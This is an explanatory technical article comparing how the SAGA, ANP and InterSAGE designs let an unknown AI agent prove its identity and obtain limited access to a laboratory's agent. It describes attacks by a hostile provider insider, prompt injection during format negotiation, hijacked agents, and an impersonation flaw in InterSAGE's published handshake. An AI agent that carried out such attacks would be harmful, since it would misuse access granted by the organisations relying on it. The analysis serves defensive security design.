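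In the chemist's case, the argument for OAuth is stronger. Her university has a contract with the company, and the company has an arrangement with the laboratory. These organisations could use the three finished standards now to show the laboratory whose authority the property agent is using and to limit what a thief could do with that authority. They would still need to agree on common fields, which the drafts are meant to define. A new identity layer would cost them more and would not reveal the agent's intentions either.

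The argument is weaker when the organisations have no earlier relationship. In MCP's preferred solution, an agent uses a web address as its identifier. The login server fetches the agent's details from that address, and MCP lets the server accept only domains it trusts. The laboratory can thus recognise an agent that nobody registered in advance, but it still needs a reason to trust the agent's domain.

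## SAGA, ANP and InterSAGE: who vouches for an unknown agent

Suppose the chemist's planner switches to a start-up's property agent, which the national laboratory has never dealt with. The new agent asks the laboratory's simulation agent to run twelve jobs. It can prove that it holds a private key, but the laboratory has no contract with the start-up and no reason to link that key to anyone it trusts.

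Three published designs would let the laboratory rely on someone else to vouch for the agent. In SAGA, this is a central service that checks who registered the agent. In the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), it is whoever controls the agent's web domain. In InterSAGE, it is a registry that signs a statement of who built the agent, what code it contains and who operates it.

### How SAGA lets one agent contact another

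*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which people register themselves and their agents with a central service, called the provider. Someone at the start-up opens an account with an email address and a passphrase, and an outside identity service confirms that they are a real person. This check stops an agent from opening an account by itself.

The start-up's user then makes the agent's keys, including a long-term access key and a batch of one-time keys. The user signs the public halves of these keys, along with the agent's internet address, and sends them to the provider. The provider checks that no other agent has the same name or address and signs the whole record.

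The laboratory registers its simulation agent in the same way. It also gives the provider rules on who may contact the agent, and how many one-time keys each caller may have:

```
*@startup.example:property_agent    12
*@startup.example:*                  3
*@university.example:*              20
```

The asterisk matches any name, and the most specific matching rule applies, so the start-up's property agent may have 12 keys and its other agents three each. First contact goes as follows.

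1. The property agent asks the provider for access to the simulation agent.
2. The provider checks the rules. If the property agent has keys left, the provider sends it one, along with the simulation agent's address, and reduces its allowance by one.
3. The property agent checks the laboratory's signatures and opens an encrypted connection, on which both agents present certificates.
4. It sends the one-time key and its own record, signed by the provider. The simulation agent checks both.
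5. The two agents compute a shared secret.
6. The simulation agent makes an access token containing an expiry time, a maximum number of requests and the property agent's public access key. It encrypts the token with the shared secret and sends it.
7. The property agent attaches the token to each request. The simulation agent checks that the token belongs to this caller, has not expired and has requests left.

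Step 5 uses Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets two parties compute the same secret without sending it. In a toy version, both agents know the numbers 5 and 23. The simulation agent's private key is 6, so its public key is the remainder when 5^6 is divided by 23, which is 8. The property agent's private key is 15, which gives it the public key 19. Each agent raises the other's public key to the power of its own private key:

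19^6 mod 23 = 2

8^15 mod 23 = 2

An eavesdropper who sees 8 and 19 would need one of the private keys to get the same answer. Finding one is easy with numbers this small but impractical with SAGA's 256-bit keys.

Another agent that copied the token would fail the check in step 7. An attacker who also stole the property agent's keys could use the token, but only up to its limits. If each token allows ten requests, the 12 one-time keys allow 120 requests before the laboratory has to renew the allowance.

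If an agent misbehaves, the laboratory can change its rules so that the provider gives that agent no more keys. Step 7 doesn't include a check against the rules, so the laboratory should also delete any tokens its own agent has already issued. The laboratory can't shut down the start-up's agent, because only the user who registered an agent can deactivate it.

SAGA blocks any caller that matches no rule. The provider can confirm that a real person registered the start-up's agent, but the laboratory must decide in advance whether to admit the start-up's agents. If the laboratory admitted every registered agent, it would know whom to hold responsible for a problem but not whether an agent's work was any good.

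### What the proofs and measurements cover

In conference slides also titled *SAGA*, Syros, Suri and colleagues (2026) report modelling the protocol in Verifpal and ProVerif, two programs for analysing cryptographic protocols. They proved that registration and communication between agents are authentic, and that outsiders can't read the agents' messages. The proofs apply to the models, not to the running software, and assume an attacker who can intercept and invent messages but can't break the encryption. The researchers also state that SAGA isn't meant to prevent prompt injection.

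The researchers also tested SAGA against eight kinds of attack. It blocked seven, including attempts by an agent to use somebody else's token and to register copies of itself. In the eighth, the hostile agent had a valid token, so SAGA could only limit how long the agent had access and how many requests it made.

The security checks add little delay because the agents contact the provider only when they need a new token:

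Delay = (round trip to provider + 7 ms) × number of tokens needed

If a round trip takes 150 milliseconds and each token covers ten requests, 100 requests would need ten tokens, which would add 1.57 seconds. Allowing 50 requests per token would cut the added time to 0.31 seconds, but a hijacked agent could make five times as many requests with each token.

In tests with agents in Asia and Europe and a provider in the western United States, SAGA added 0.165 seconds to each task. This was 0.58% of the 28 seconds an expense report took. The paper gives an upper limit of 0.6% for its calendar task, but the overhead calculated from its own figures is 0.3%.

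SAGA's share of the total time grows as models get faster. In *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*, Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026) repeated the calendar task with a newer model and spread the provider's own servers across the United States. The model needed only 8.3 seconds and SAGA added 0.32 seconds, or 3.5% of the total. That delay is still negligible compared with an overnight wait in a supercomputer's queue.

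Two of SAGA's assumptions are harder for a laboratory to accept. Every agent needs a public internet address, which many supercomputers' firewalls rule out. All the organisations must also use the same provider, because Syros and colleagues leave cooperation between providers to future work.

### What a dishonest provider could do

SAGA assumes that the provider follows the protocol, though it may be curious about its users. Laws and colleagues, two of whom helped to design SAGA, dropped that assumption and carried out 16 attacks from inside the provider. In the chemist's case, a hostile insider could:

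- register an agent without checking who owns it
- give that agent a key for the simulation agent, against the laboratory's rules
- tell the laboratory that an agent has been blocked, and do nothing
- copy users' email addresses and passwords
- corrupt a registration, which could lock out its owner permanently because each person may have only one account.

The agents exchange their data directly, so the insider would not normally see the chemist's molecules. SAGA's design also has a separate certificate authority to vouch for users' keys, but in the software that Syros and colleagues tested, that authority was part of the provider. A hostile provider could therefore have issued false certificates too, and perhaps placed itself between two agents.

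Laws and colleagues tested three defences.

| Defence | How it works | Share of SAGA's normal throughput |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replication | Four servers keep copies of the records and three must agree on each decision, so one hostile server can't change it | About 1% |
| Monitoring | The cloud operator compares each request with the resulting change in the database | About 95% |
| Auditing | Users send test requests to which they already know the right answer | About 85% |

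Monitoring caught every attack in the researchers' test after a short delay, but the laboratory also has to trust the cloud operator. Replication prevents false decisions instead of detecting them afterwards, but it doesn't stop an insider from copying private data. A mixed system could reserve replication for the most sensitive agents.

An audit might register two agents whose rules forbid contact and check that the provider keeps them apart. If the provider cheats on a share *a* of requests, and users make *m* checks every *d* seconds, the average time to catch it is:

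d / (1 − (1 − a)^m)

If the provider is checked three times every 15 seconds, the formula gives 23 seconds when it cheats on 30% of requests and more than eight minutes when it cheats on 1%. The formula assumes the provider cheats at random, but a provider that cheated only the national laboratory could pass every other user's audit indefinitely.

### ANP and identifiers that lead to a key

ANP needs no central provider. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) describes its three layers: one for identity and encryption, one for agreeing on a format, and one for finding agents and giving them tasks.

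The identity layer uses decentralised identifiers (DIDs), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium. A DID is a permanent name that leads to a document containing the owner's public key. There are several kinds. ANP's web-based identifiers build on one called did:web, which uses ordinary web addresses. The start-up's agent might have this identifier:

`did:web:startup.example:agents:property`

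To find its key, the simulation agent removes `did:web:`, changes the remaining colons to slashes and adds a file name:

`https://startup.example/agents/property/did.json`

The file at that address might contain:

```json
{
  "id": "did:web:startup.example:agents:property",
  "verificationMethod": [{
    "id": "did:web:startup.example:agents:property#key-1",
    "type": "Multikey",
    "controller": "did:web:startup.example:agents:property",
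    "publicKeyMultibase": "z6Mk..."
  }],
  "authentication": ["#key-1"]
}
```

The last line marks this key as one the owner uses to log in. The property agent signs its request with the matching private key, and the simulation agent checks the signature with the public key from the file. The laboratory and the start-up don't have to exchange keys or open accounts with each other first.

### What control of a domain proves

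A successful check shows that the caller holds a key published by someone who controls `startup.example`. If the laboratory already knows that the domain belongs to a company it trusts, the check is good evidence that the request came from that company.

It doesn't show whether the company is honest or its predictions are accurate. Anyone can register a domain with a respectable-sounding name for a few dollars. An intruder who takes over the start-up's web server can replace the key in the file, and if the start-up lets its domain lapse, the next owner can publish a new key under the old identifier. The laboratory could guard against a sudden change by remembering the key it saw last time, but that doesn't help on first contact.

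An ANP agent also publishes a description of its abilities and how to log in. The owner writes this description, as with A2A's signed cards. Anbiaee and colleagues warn that a malicious agent could claim valuable abilities to attract tasks. A DID stops two agents from having the same identifier, but not from having similar names or making the same claims.

### Agreeing on a format with a stranger

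Two agents with verified keys may still use different formats, so ANP's middle layer lets them agree on one before the work starts. The start-up's agent might, for example, expect energies in electronvolts, while the simulation agent reports them in kilojoules per mole. One electronvolt per molecule is about 96 kilojoules per mole, so a mix-up would make the results useless. The agents can also choose another protocol for the exchange, such as Agora, in which agents write their agreed format into a document that others can reuse.

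This suits science, where a new instrument or calculation may have no standard format. But the simulation agent has to read proposals from a largely unknown agent. If the two negotiate in ordinary language, a hostile agent can attempt prompt injection before the laboratory has given it any task or permission. The laboratory could avoid this by offering a fixed list of formats, but it would lose the flexibility that negotiation is meant to provide.

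### What InterSAGE adds

A web certificate doesn't show who built an agent, what code it runs or who authorised its use, as Zou, Guo and colleagues point out in *InterSAGE* (2026). InterSAGE, which is unrelated to SAGA despite its name, proposes an Agent Identity Card that records four things:

- the developer, identified by a signing key
- the code, identified by a hash
- the person who operates the agent, identified through an existing login service
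- the organisation and environment in which it runs.

A Global Agent Registry checks these details and signs the card. Someone who stole the operator's password could not use it to make a card for different code or claim a different developer. However, the registry checks the code only when it issues the card, so the start-up could run different code afterwards.

The card also sets a limit on the agent's permissions. When two agents meet, each session gets only the permissions that appear on both cards and in the receiving organisation's policy:

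| Source | Permissions |
| --- | --- |
| Start-up's card | Submit jobs, read results, search public data |
| Laboratory's card | Submit jobs, read results, delete files |
| Laboratory's policy for start-ups | Submit jobs, read results |
| Session | Submit jobs, read results |

If the laboratory's staff mistakenly set the policy to "allow everything", the start-up still couldn't delete files, because its card doesn't include that permission. Neither SAGA's contact rules nor a web-based DID provides this second limit. But the start-up's card must list supercomputer jobs from the beginning, even though its agent is contacting the laboratory because it can't run them itself.

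InterSAGE adds these checks to existing protocols. An A2A request would carry the session's permissions, and an agent that advertised a skill through ANP would include a signed certificate for it. The laboratory would check who signed the certificate, whether it belonged to this agent, whether the skill needed more permissions than the card allowed, and whether the certificate was still valid. A start-up could sign the certificate for a skill it wrote itself, and endorsement by the registry is optional, so a valid certificate doesn't show that the skill works well.

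### InterSAGE's untested assumptions

Zou and colleagues consider an attacker who can intercept and replay messages and may control an agent's program through prompt injection. They assume that the registry is honest and that the attacker can't reach the kernel, the protected software that holds the agent's key and signs on its behalf. Each signed log entry contains a hash of the previous one, so a hijacked agent can't change earlier entries without being detected.

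The second assumption is weak when the partner is the attacker. A dishonest start-up would run the kernel on its own computers. The lowest of InterSAGE's three protection levels keeps the key in a restricted-access file, so the start-up could copy the key and sign an invented history. Secure hardware would make this much harder, and regularly publishing the latest hash would limit how much of the log the start-up could rewrite.

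Zou and colleagues say they "prove" InterSAGE's security properties, but they give only informal arguments and leave formal proofs, benchmarks and simulated attacks to later papers. They also compare InterSAGE with other systems and conclude that it has the widest coverage, but this is their own assessment of design documents.

The published steps for first contact show why formal checking is needed. Each agent generates a random number, signs it, and sends the number and signature to the other. Normally, each agent would sign the number it *received*, to prove that it was answering this particular caller. Under the published steps, a hostile agent that received the start-up's signed number could forward it to the laboratory and pose as the start-up.

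The agents then make their shared secret by hashing the two numbers and two signatures they exchanged. Anyone who intercepted those values could compute the same secret. Diffie-Hellman is designed to prevent this. A separate encrypted connection would keep out eavesdroppers but not a hostile partner. Both problems look easy to fix in a full specification.

### Which risks move

Anbiaee and colleagues compare MCP, A2A, Agora and ANP on twelve risks that arise at different stages, from an agent's registration to its updates. They score each risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 3 and multiply the two, and a result of 6 counts as high. They based the scores on specifications, published research and expert judgement, not on attacks on all four protocols or records of real incidents. Their one experiment concerns MCP, where two servers can offer tools with the same name.

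ANP does best at registration because its identifiers are unique and backed by keys. Agora lets agents declare their own identities, which makes impersonation easier. A2A is in between. Its OAuth tokens limit the damage an impostor can do, but nothing makes agents' names unique across organisations. The study describes A2A's cards as unsigned, although version 1.0 allows companies to sign them.

ANP's advantage shrinks once the agents are working. A genuine agent may use a software package that nobody has verified, and old permissions may remain valid after an update. If several parts of the system accept the same identity, an intruder who takes over one part may be able to use that identity in the others. Strong identity therefore makes an agent harder to impersonate, but it also gives an intruder more to gain from taking one over. Anbiaee and colleagues rate all four protocols at medium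 to high risk in the update stage.

SAGA and InterSAGE, which the study doesn't cover, also move risks. SAGA prevents a stranger from simply inventing an identity, but an insider at the provider can still create one. InterSAGE makes the registry's signing key the most valuable target, since anyone who stole it could issue a card for any agent. Zou and colleagues suggest splitting the registry among several organisations, which would then need rules for accepting one another's cards.

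### Central or decentralised trust

A central service can check people once for everyone and block a bad agent everywhere. That would help an open research platform such as Infinite more than a national laboratory that has to approve its outside users anyway. The laboratory also might not want another organisation to control who can reach its agents.

With ANP, no single break-in exposes every agent, but each laboratory has to decide for itself which domains to trust. Decentralised directories also require trust. Laws and colleagues note that AGNTCY's directory is spread over many computers but isn't designed to handle hostile ones among them.

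The chemist's three organisations could sensibly identify agents by domain, keep a short list of approved domains, and limit the number of requests, as SAGA does. The start-up would get onto the list by signing a contract with the laboratory, or because the university vouched for it. The laboratory would still need something like token exchange to learn whose computing time to use, because SAGA's and InterSAGE's tokens identify the start-up's agent but not the chemist.

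| | SAGA | ANP | InterSAGE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who vouches | The provider, for the person who registered the agent | Whoever controls the domain, for the agent's key | The registry, for the developer, code, operator and environment |
| How access ends | The laboratory changes its rules and deletes existing tokens, or the owner deactivates the agent | The owner removes the key, or the laboratory blocks the identifier | The operator or registry revokes the card, which also cancels any cards derived from it |
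| What is logged | The provider records registrations and remaining keys, but not the agents' messages | Each organisation decides | Each agent's kernel signs a linked record of its actions |
| What a dishonest but verified agent can still do | Keep data, return false results and misuse its access up to the request limit | Keep data, return false results and misuse any access the laboratory grants | Keep data, return false results and misuse its session permissions |
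| Evidence of use outside the authors' tests | Not established | Anbiaee and colleagues mention early practical use but name no organisation | Not established, and the authors report no tests of their own |
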